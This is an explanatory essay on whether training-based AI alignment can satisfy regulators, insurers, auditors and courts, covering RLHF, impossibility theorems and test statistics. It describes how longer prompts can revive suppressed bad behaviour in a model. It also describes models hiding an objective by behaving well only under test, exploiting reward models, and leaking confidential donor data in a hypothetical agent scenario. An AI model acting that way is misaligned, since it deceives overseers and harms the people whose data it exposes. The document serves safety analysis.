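# Can training-based AI alignment meet institutional standards of proof? The critique and the replies

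## The argument and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Developers align large language models, which power chatbots and "agents" that carry out tasks with software tools, mainly through training. They use examples, human or AI feedback, or written principles to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They then measure how the model misbehaves, correct it and measure again, an approach known as empirical alignment.

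Critics doubt that this cycle yields what regulators, auditors, insurers and courts need. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), for instance, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs cannot show that it lacks a hidden objective. Advocates of empirical alignment point to measured improvement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic that cut the rate of serious misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas from 22% to about 1%.

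Suppose a charity gives an AI agent access to its donor records. The agent answers email, corrects addresses, writes thank-you letters and decides whether to refund mistaken gifts. The records contain bank details and giving histories, and the charity has told the agent not to send them to anyone outside. Someone claiming to be the charity's new accountant then asks the agent for a list of the largest donors. A well-trained agent will usually refuse. The dispute is over whether "usually" is good enough for the charity's insurer or the data protection regulator.

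### How developers train a model to behave

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers adjust its parameters until it predicts large collections of text well. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the resulting model as a conditional probability distribution, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Later training changes this distribution.

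In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers instead of writing them. An annotator might see two replies to the supposed accountant, one with the donor list attached and one that refers the request to staff, and mark the referral as better. From many such comparisons developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

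$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of three points means about 95%. The developers then adjust the language model so that it earns high scores, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score over prompts and responses. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may drift and exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

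RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human judgements. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with a "constitution" of about ten written principles. In the supervised phase, the model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tune the model on the final rewrites. In the reinforcement phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, mixed with human judgements about helpfulness, train the reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

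In both methods, the written rules shape the training labels, but neither teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that does. The researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful. They put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, record its reasoning and answer, delete the rules from the record, and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward model that can consult the rules. The resulting model writes out its reasoning about the applicable policy before it answers. If trained this way, the charity's agent might note that donor data is confidential and that it cannot confirm the sender's identity, and then decline.

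Developers now combine these methods. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about their constitution, on demonstrations of careful answers to hard questions and in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the model released that September, describes training on many worked examples of how the company's written rules, the Model Spec, apply in practice. Both companies aim for judgement that carries over to situations the examples don't cover.

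### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Critics often object that a trained model is merely probabilistic. This can mean that its outputs are randomly sampled, that its behavior is a trained tendency, or that the evidence about it is statistical. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

Random sampling is the most literal meaning. When a model writes, software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model has assigned, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to reason about safety rules and drew eight responses to each harmful prompt. The models answered safely more than half the time on a significant fraction of the prompts where a single draw had given an unsafe answer. If the charity's agent resembled those models,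 whether the false accountant succeeded could depend on the draw.

Developers can switch this randomness off. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that picks support measures for students. A fixed computation scores five possible actions and the software takes the one with the highest score, so identical inputs always lead to the same action. The charity could have its agent built in a similar way. But such an agent would also repeat its bad decisions, and might send the donor list every time that particular email comes in.

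Training gives a model tendencies by changing the probabilities of its outputs. The RLHF objective is an average score, which a leak lowers and a refusal raises, but no term in the formula forbids any output. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how often OpenAI's models comply with the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 of its clauses. Compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the two later models scored 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they used everyday prompts that don't try to trick the model and did not weight them by importance or by how often such situations occur. The 89% figure therefore doesn't mean that 11% of real conversations go wrong, but it does indicate that a model trained on a written rule still doesn't always follow it.

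Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, call the guarantees from such training "fundamentally statistical rather than formal". *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is disposed to do from what it is able to do. This distinction has little to do with randomness. For example, a mailing program with no access to the donor list cannot leak it, even if the program picks at random among three approved thank-you letters.

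Finally, statistical evidence concerns what people know about the model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes easy, though every task could be completed safely. Astra's rate of data exfiltration, the improper release of information, was 4.3%, against 14.1% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. With an added policy on when the agent must stop and ask the user, Astra's rate was 4.5%. OpenAI designed these cases to be hard, so the charity could not estimate its own risk from these rates. In a different test, which planted tempting shortcuts around very difficult problems, Astra did not try to exploit any of them, but OpenAI cautioned that a zero rate "does not establish" respect for every boundary in real use.

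This uncertainty would remain even if the agent behaved perfectly. An agent that leaks once in ten thousand attempts will still pass all of a thousand tests about nine times in ten, and its clean record will look the same as that of an agent that never leaks.

### Institutional scrutiny and the argument in premises

In this debate, institutional scrutiny means review by a body outside the development team that can withhold something the developer or user needs. A regulator can refuse permission, an auditor can withhold a favourable opinion, an insurer can refuse cover, and a court can rule against the developer or the user. The charity could face all four over the same agent. Institutional scrutiny is unrelated to strict scrutiny, the test under which US courts uphold certain laws only if the government shows that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

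In its general form the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Developers make language models behave well mainly by training them, and judge the result mainly by testing behaviour.
2. Training makes bad behaviour rarer but does not make it impossible.
3. Tests sample a limited range of situations, so they support statistical conclusions only, and only about situations like those in the tests.
4. Institutions that review high-stakes systems need more than such conclusions.
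5. Therefore training-based alignment, on its own, cannot satisfy those institutions.

Developers concede much of this. OpenAI's caution about its own zero rate is close to the premise about tests, and Guo and Wolfe's figures fit the premise about training. The words "on its own" also make the conclusion easier to accept than it first appears. OpenAI calls alignment its primary lever but adds monitoring, so its case does not depend on training alone. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) go further. Drawing on system safety, the engineering field that studies accidents in complex technology, they argue that no choice about the model alone can make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on where and how people use it. If they are right, a mathematical proof about the model would be insufficient too.

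Most of the disagreement is about the claim that institutions need "more". Pitkäranta (2025), in *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models*, comes closest to stating the whole argument in one sentence, saying that by itself, training with human or AI feedback does "not satisfy governance-grade requirements" in institutions, which need an audit trail and deliberation. Pitkäranta makes the remark in passing, in a paper on hospital funding. That setting explains it, because hospital payment software assigns each patient's stay to a payment group by explicit rules, and an auditor should be able to trace every assignment to a particular rule. This is a sound reason to distrust a language model in that job, but it has little bearing on insurers, whose business is pricing uncertain events.

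"More" cannot simply mean certainty either. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, criticises RLHF as correction from outside and proposes building AI systems from competing modules for which good behaviour is the easiest option. But Chai accepts that such a design cannot guarantee good behaviour and can at most make misalignment difficult, detectable and correctable. If institutions required certainty, the critics' own alternatives would fail along with training.

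### Four demands an institution may make

An institution that wants more than a good test record may want a bound on failure, evidence that a danger is absent, a decision it can reproduce, or an enforced prohibition. The argument needs different premises for each of these.

Suppose the charity's insurer asks for a bound, say that the agent will disclose donor records in fewer than one in 100,000 emails. This is a statistical statement, so the premise that institutions need something beyond statistics is false for this insurer. The critic then has to argue more narrowly that no practical number of tests can establish so low a rate, or that the test emails differ from those a determined fraudster will send (a case of distribution shift). Either objection may be correct, but both depend on the figure the insurer names and on the quality of the tests. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept that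 behavioural evidence is often adequate for claims of moderate consequence, such as limits on bias or on a narrow capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance for AI companies and lists what an audit at each level could miss. At the level labelled "high", a conclusion is highly likely to be true, but extremely sophisticated deception could still escape notice. Even an audit at the top level could miss wholly new methods of evasion.

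A regulator might instead want evidence that the agent has no hidden objective, e.g. a disposition to pass donor data to an outsider whenever it judges that nobody is watching. The size of the test sample then matters much less, because a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, could behave well in every test. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such a model would leave the same record as one without a hidden objective. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) claims more broadly that the properties most important to governance are typically not identifiable from outcomes alone. This version of the argument barely depends on the premise about training. Even if training had removed a hidden objective, a record of outputs could not prove it, and the regulator would need other evidence, for example from the model's internal computations.

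How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure could do. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) argues that judging alignment after the fact is not enough for critical public decisions, because one bad action could outweigh all the benefits of using the system, and that people would want the system's objective to be clear and verified beforehand. A charity that could lose its donors' bank details faces a similar risk on a smaller scale. Demanding prior verification would be hard to justify for an agent that only drafts thank-you letters, which staff read before posting.

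Reproducibility matters when someone contests a particular decision. Suppose a donor asks a charity to return a mistaken gift, the charity's agent refuses, and months later a court wants to know how it reached that result. Kumar, in *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, calls the relevant standard record-determinism, which requires that the preserved record of a decision uniquely determine its outcome. Of the three meanings of "probabilistic", only random sampling conflicts with this standard, and Kumar allows that a record capturing every source of randomness would satisfy it. The charity could therefore meet the standard by keeping better records, without improving the agent's alignment, and a court could replay the refusal exactly and still find it wrong.

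The charity's own rule that donor records never leave the organisation is a prohibition, and here the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about training. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can lower the rate at which attacks succeed but cannot enforce a ban. More tests would not help, because an agent that passes them all can still attach the file. The charity would do better to remove that ability, using a separate program that checks each outgoing message and blocks any attachment from the donor database. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that coded checks like this could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three collections of test tasks for agents. The rest still depend on the agent's judgement. For example, a program can easily stop a spreadsheet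 from going to an unknown address, but it will struggle to notice that a thank-you letter to the right person mentions how much the neighbours gave.

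## Mathematical limits on what training can remove

Critics who hold that training makes bad behaviour rarer but never impossible can cite several theorems. Each describes a worst case, and how much that case matters to the charity's insurer or regulator depends largely on who can choose it. A fraudster can choose the wording of an email but not the model that reads it, which only the developer and the charity choose.

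### Prompts that bring suppressed behaviour back

The theorem closest to the critics' premise comes from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and rates a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. It then describes the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

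$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved component's share before anyone types a prompt. The components are a mathematical description, not separate pieces of software. Wolf and colleagues motivate this description by noting that the training data come from many sources, some polite and some toxic. In this description, alignment training makes $\alpha$ small.

A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief under Bayes' rule. If $w$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component after a prompt $s$, then

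$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The last fraction compares how probable the prompt is under each component. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is one in a million and that each token of an email supplies 0.1 nats of evidence for the ill-behaved component. Nats measure evidence on a natural-logarithm scale, so each token multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$, and $n$ tokens multiply them by $e^{0.1n}$. The odds become even when $0.1n = \ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$, at about 138 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. Another 46 tokens raise the ill-behaved component's weight to 99%.

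The logarithm makes this result awkward for training-based alignment. If training had made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the email would need only 69 more tokens. An attacker can therefore use a few more lines of text to undo a reduction in $\alpha$ that developers may have worked hard to achieve.

The theorem itself needs two conditions. The ill-behaved component must stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt comes before. The components must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence can supply more than $\beta$ nats of evidence on average, however long the text already is. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt then exists which pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any small $\varepsilon$, and that its length in sentences need not exceed

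$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Under the same or somewhat stronger conditions, the usual extra protections only lengthen the required prompt. Instructions at the start of a conversation lengthen the prompt in proportion to their own length. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\log n$ inside the brackets, so a thousand answers add only about 7 nats. Switching off random sampling doesn't help either, because once the ill-behaved component dominates, the most probable answer is a bad one.

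Wolf and colleagues also tried to measure these quantities in Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. For two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which corresponds to weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. For a 13-billion-parameter chat model, the fitted values implied that a prompt of about three sentences would make it behave badly, close to the length at which it actually did. In the same experiment, $\beta$ was five times smaller for a model without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour less probable but also easier to single out with a prompt. They call these values approximations, and results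 for two behaviours in one older model family cannot establish the values for models sold in 2026.

### Whether real models fit, and whether tiny probabilities matter

A small positive probability of bad behaviour is not enough for this theorem to apply, because its two conditions must also hold. The theorem is often summarised as "anything with a non-zero probability can be prompted out of the model", which is too strong. Imagine an agent that leaks the donor list in one email out of a million, purely at random, whatever the email contains. No wording can raise its probability of leaking. The theorem does not apply to this agent because it has no component that goes on behaving badly once a prompt has favoured it.

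Whether real models meet the conditions is an empirical question. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so the mixture formula adds no restriction. Requiring the ill-behaved component to stay bad after every prompt is a much stronger assumption. It could fail if training taught a model to be more careful when a prompt looks like an attack, because the component that the attacker had strengthened would then no longer misbehave reliably. In support of the conditions, Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent good and bad examples of a behaviour in separate clusters, and they point to the many users who have got chatbots to break their rules by asking them to play a malicious character. They leave the question of how far actual models decompose in this way to future work.

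The evidence a prompt can supply may also be limited. If the charity's agent read only the first 100 tokens of each email, then at 0.1 nats per token a fraudster could raise a weight of one in a million to at most about 2%. Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail in theory. It would be hard to accept in practice because people use agents to read long documents and correspondence.

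The formula is more reassuring for ordinary mail. Text typical of the well-behaved component lowers $w$ on average, so a long, normal exchange with a donor makes a leak less likely. If leaks occurred at random in one email per million, a charity that receives 50,000 emails a year would expect one leak every twenty years, a risk that an insurer could price.

Großmann (2026) objects in the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even a tiny failure rate produces frequent failures at scale. At a rate of one in a million, a service that handles ten million messages a day would have ten failures daily. Großmann adds that one failure can affect many other systems if an agent copies itself, and that competition may favour performance over alignment. He agrees that many uses don't require perfect behaviour. His argument from repeated use is arithmetic and holds for any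 large service, but it concerns expected losses, which insurers and safety regulators already handle in other industries.

If real models come close to meeting the conditions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the theorem gives good support to a critic who wants an enforced prohibition. For an insurer who wants a bound, it shows only that the bound has to specify whose emails it covers.

### Feedback that is wrong in some situations

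Training can also fail because the people giving feedback are mistaken. In the single-author working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) asks how much damage these mistakes must do when they are systematic and confined to certain situations. Suppose annotators compare replies to refund requests and tend to misjudge replies to one kind of request, such as those from relatives of elderly donors. Let $h$ be the share of all situations that are of this kind.

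Gaikwad imagines two possible worlds that differ only in these situations, so that the best reply in one world is the wrong reply in the other. In one world an annotator picks the better reply with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, in the other with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. Everywhere else the annotators' choices are coin flips. The developer collects at most $n$ comparisons without knowing which world it is in. If $g$ is the average value lost by training for the wrong world, then under any training method the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

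$$\frac{g}{4}\, e^{-n h \kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

In the proof, only comparisons in the affected situations help to tell the worlds apart. On average, at most $nh$ comparisons are of this kind, and each supplies at most $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ nats of evidence, so the expected total is at most $nh\,\kappa(\varepsilon)$ nats. A standard statistical inequality converts this bound into a minimum probability of picking the wrong world.

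This guaranteed loss shrinks exponentially as the developer collects more comparisons, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If $h = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that annotators are right either 60% or 40% of the time, the bound is about 11% of $g$ with 1,000 comparisons and below 0.01% with 10,000. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands. On this reading, the formula shows how much data is needed to reduce the guaranteed loss and leaves open whether training can succeed.

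However, the evidence count assumes that the labels look different in the two worlds. They may look the same, which strengthens the critics' case. Suppose annotators favour granting these refunds 60% of the time. They are right 60% of the time if granting is correct, and 40% of the time if refusing is correct. These are exactly Gaikwad's two worlds, but the developer sees the same labels in both. His $\kappa$ compares how often the labels are correct, which the developer cannot observe. The lower bound still holds, but it understates the problem, because in this case no number of comparisons would reduce the loss.

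The same gap affects the remedy. Gaikwad shows that a flag marking the affected situations would remove the barrier, because the developer could then concentrate its comparisons on them. With the figures above, about 230 comparisons on flagged requests, drawn from some 23,000 requests, would reduce the expected loss to 1% of $g$. But a flag only helps if the labels on flagged requests carry some information about which world is the real one. Where they don't, someone better informed has to decide, such as a staff member who can check whether the relative has legal authority to act. Gaikwad suggests using such adjudicated comparisons, but only to estimate the size of the bias.

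More feedback from the same annotators will not correct an error they share, but independent checks might. Gaikwad argues that the bound also covers training on written principles or AI feedback wherever the signal is biased. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask any developer, whatever its training method, how it looks for shared errors in its feedback.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) approaches the same difficulty through information theory. It models feedback as a channel with limited capacity. People compress their values into judgements, then express those judgements as ratings, and information can be lost at either step. The paper uses the channel's capacity to derive lower and upper bounds on error. It offers a possible explanation for why models get better at following instructions on average but still deviate in some ways, such as by flattering the user. Neither this model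 nor Gaikwad's implies that an agent must break a rule on which all the annotators agree. The annotators' judgements on the charity's ban on sending out bank details are about as clear as such judgements get.

### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper for an academic workshop, that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, resist manipulation and remain affordable to train. Their argument starts from disagreement among the people giving feedback. In their example, annotators in San Francisco rate a blunt answer as helpful and annotators in Tokyo rate it as harmful. Collecting both views makes the reward model noisier, and the usual ways of suppressing noise pull the model back towards the majority view.

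They give each property a definition:

- A model is $\varepsilon$-representative if the reward model's estimate of its value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the average value that the whole population would assign to it.
- It is $\delta$-robust if its average value stays above a set minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$ when someone disturbs its inputs, its training data or its surroundings.
- Training is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

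For a global population, with $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 and $\delta$ below 0.001, Sahoo and colleagues say the computation requires at least on the order of $2^d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. At $d = 50$, $2^d$ is about $10^{15}$. They also estimate that true global representation would take 10 to 100 million samples, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 they attribute to current practice.

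They describe this as a proof, but the argument consists of an informal statement and a sketch of each trade-off, and the definitions do not fit the sketches well. Representativeness, as defined, only requires an accurate estimate of an average. If approval runs from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,500 people is enough to estimate the average approval of a given model to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. Finding a good model is harder than rating one, but the definition doesn't require a good model. A model that everybody detested would count as representative, provided that the reward model recorded their disapproval correctly. Similarly, the robustness definition concerns disturbances drawn at random, while the argument about the computation required depends on finding the worst disturbance, which is much harder.

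Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the problem in particular settings. They also propose ways to reduce it, such as settling on a core of about 30 values drawn from human rights, or defending only against plausible attacks. Institutions often make these choices already. A data protection regulator has a statute that settles whether bank details are confidential, and it does not need the charity's agent to reflect every culture's view. The trade-off they describe may well be real for a chatbot that serves the whole world, and it is a reason to ask whose values such a chatbot reflects. But it is not yet an established theorem, and even if it were, it would have little bearing on whether training can meet an institution's standard of proof.

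### Rice's theorem and machines that halt

The broadest argument comes from computability theory, the study of which problems computer programs can and cannot solve. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. "Never discloses donor records" is such a property.

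Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the reasoning with a contradiction. Suppose a perfect checker could read any program's code and report whether the program was aligned. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program leaks the records if the checker approves it and behaves impeccably if the checker rejects it. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

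In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used a similar argument to show that no general procedure can decide whether an AI system will harm people. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways that nobody can predict. That conclusion goes further than undecidability, which rules out a method that works for all programs. A particular program can still be fully understood, and programmers do prove individual programs correct.

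Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but reply that it concerns arbitrary programs. A developer needs to check only its own program, and can design that program so that checking is possible. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always halts. If its input is $L$ bits long, a tester could in principle run all $2^L$ possible inputs. It is therefore decidable whether such a network is aligned with a precisely stated rule.

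Exhaustive checking is possible only in principle. An email of only 100 characters has about 800 bits, which makes more than $10^{240}$ possible emails. Melo and colleagues themselves call such checking intractable. They also warn that an agent can lose the halting property, because it runs a model in a loop that may never end, and they recommend a counter that forces it to stop. Even with the counter, they point out, a decidable system may turn out to be misaligned.

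Their more practical proposal is to pass every output through a "judge" function and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The system's final outputs are then guaranteed to satisfy the judge, though the system becomes somewhat less useful. This guarantee comes from a check outside the model rather than from training, and the hard part becomes writing a judge that recognises everything the charity would count as a disclosure.

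In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues directly. He agrees that the safety of one fixed, finite system can be decided by exhaustive search, but notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. He then uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. Finally, he applies Rice's theorem to the property of *remaining* safe and shows that, for systems that rewrite themselves, no general algorithm can predict whether a certified system will still be safe after its next modification.

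Few institutions would want a certificate covering all possible hardware, since a regulator normally reviews a specific product for a specific use. Self-modification is a more realistic worry. Gumbau Mezquita objects to certifying a system again after each change because the new version would already be acting during the check. But an institution could keep the new version switched off until the check was complete. It would then be a single fixed system again, which his own analysis treats as decidable. The remaining obstacle is the check itself, which can be too demanding to carry out. He also states that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

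All these arguments apply to software in general. Rice's theorem would also hold if engineers had written the charity's agent by hand, so it gives no reason to prefer another method of building AI to training. A trained model could still be perfectly safe, but the theorem rules out a universal method of confirming this. That limit matters most to a regulator who wants evidence that a danger is absent.

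### Hard to check even when finite

Großmann collects several of the results most relevant to actual models, which concern how hard it is to check finite networks. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that particular systems may be easy to verify, but he argues that the worst case is the right standard for anyone who asks for a general guarantee. That is fair, but the theorems don't apply when an institution asks for less, such as a low failure rate on a described stream of emails.

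Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study how many labelled examples it takes to certify, from examples alone, that a network computes exactly the intended function. For some functions, a few are enough. But giving the network slightly more capacity than it needs, in some cases a single extra logic gate, can make the required number grow exponentially with input length. Allowing a number of mistakes that grows only polynomially with input length does not bring the requirement back down.

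This result does not rule out a guarantee about the *percentage* of errors, but such a guarantee still permits a great many of them. A 100-bit input can take about $10^{30}$ values, so a network that is wrong on 1% of them is wrong on about $10^{28}$. An insurer may accept that if the charity's ordinary mail rarely contains such inputs, but a fraudster who can search for them needs to find only one.

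## What a record of clean tests can establish

An insurer may accept some error rate and still ask how many tests it takes to show that an agent meets it. Suppose the charity's agent has a fixed probability $p$ of disclosing donor records in reply to any one email. Staff test it separately on each of $n$ emails, picked at random from the kind of mail it will receive, and find no leak. The chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $p$ grows.

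### The rule of three

Statisticians turn this into a bound by asking how large $p$ could be before a clean record became a surprise. By convention a surprise has a probability below 5%, so they solve

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback call the approximation very accurate for large $n$.

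If the charity's agent passes 10,000 tests, the upper bound on its leak rate is 0.03%, so a charity that answers 50,000 emails a year could not rule out 15 leaks a year. The insurer who wanted fewer than one disclosure in 100,000 emails would need 300,000 clean tests.

The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent that leaks more often than the bound would pass less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance also depends on what the insurer believed before the tests. An insurer who initially treated every leak rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would get almost the same figure, $3/(n+1)$. One with good independent reasons to expect a safe agent could defend a lower figure.

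To pass reliably, an agent must leak far less often than the bound permits. An agent that leaks at half the permitted rate would produce a clean record over 10,000 tests only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to leak at about 1/28 of the permitted rate. A single leak in those tests raises the bound from 300 to about 470 in a million.

### Very low failure rates

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million requires three million clean tests. No surgeon could collect that many cases, but a software developer might. If each simulated email takes ten seconds and the developer runs a thousand copies of the agent at once, three million emails take a little over eight hours.

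A bound of one failure in a billion hours, roughly the level that civil aviation sets for catastrophic failures, takes much longer to establish. For a system that runs continuously with failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of $t$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the rule of three becomes $t \approx 3/\lambda$. For this bound, $t$ is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need about 34 years.

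Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, one failure would be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

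However, engineers usually fix each fault they find and test again, much as empirical alignment researchers do, and hope that the trend of improvement can replace the missing tests. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take some 340,000 years of testing. A similar limit applies to the fall from 22% to about 1% in serious misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues report. That fall is good evidence of progress, but extrapolating it to one in a million could not replace testing.

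Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly over time because engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. This risk is probably greater for language models, because retraining adjusts parameters that many behaviours share.

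They also put the question in terms of belief. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so the chance is even that it will fail within the next $t_0$ hours. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer must first see a billion. An observer who tests for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million must practically have believed in the million from the start.

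A developer's track record could supply such a belief, but not a strong one. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if $n$ earlier products all met the standard, the next one will meet it with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a developer's first eight models all met the standard, the probability for the ninth is 90%, provided that it resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

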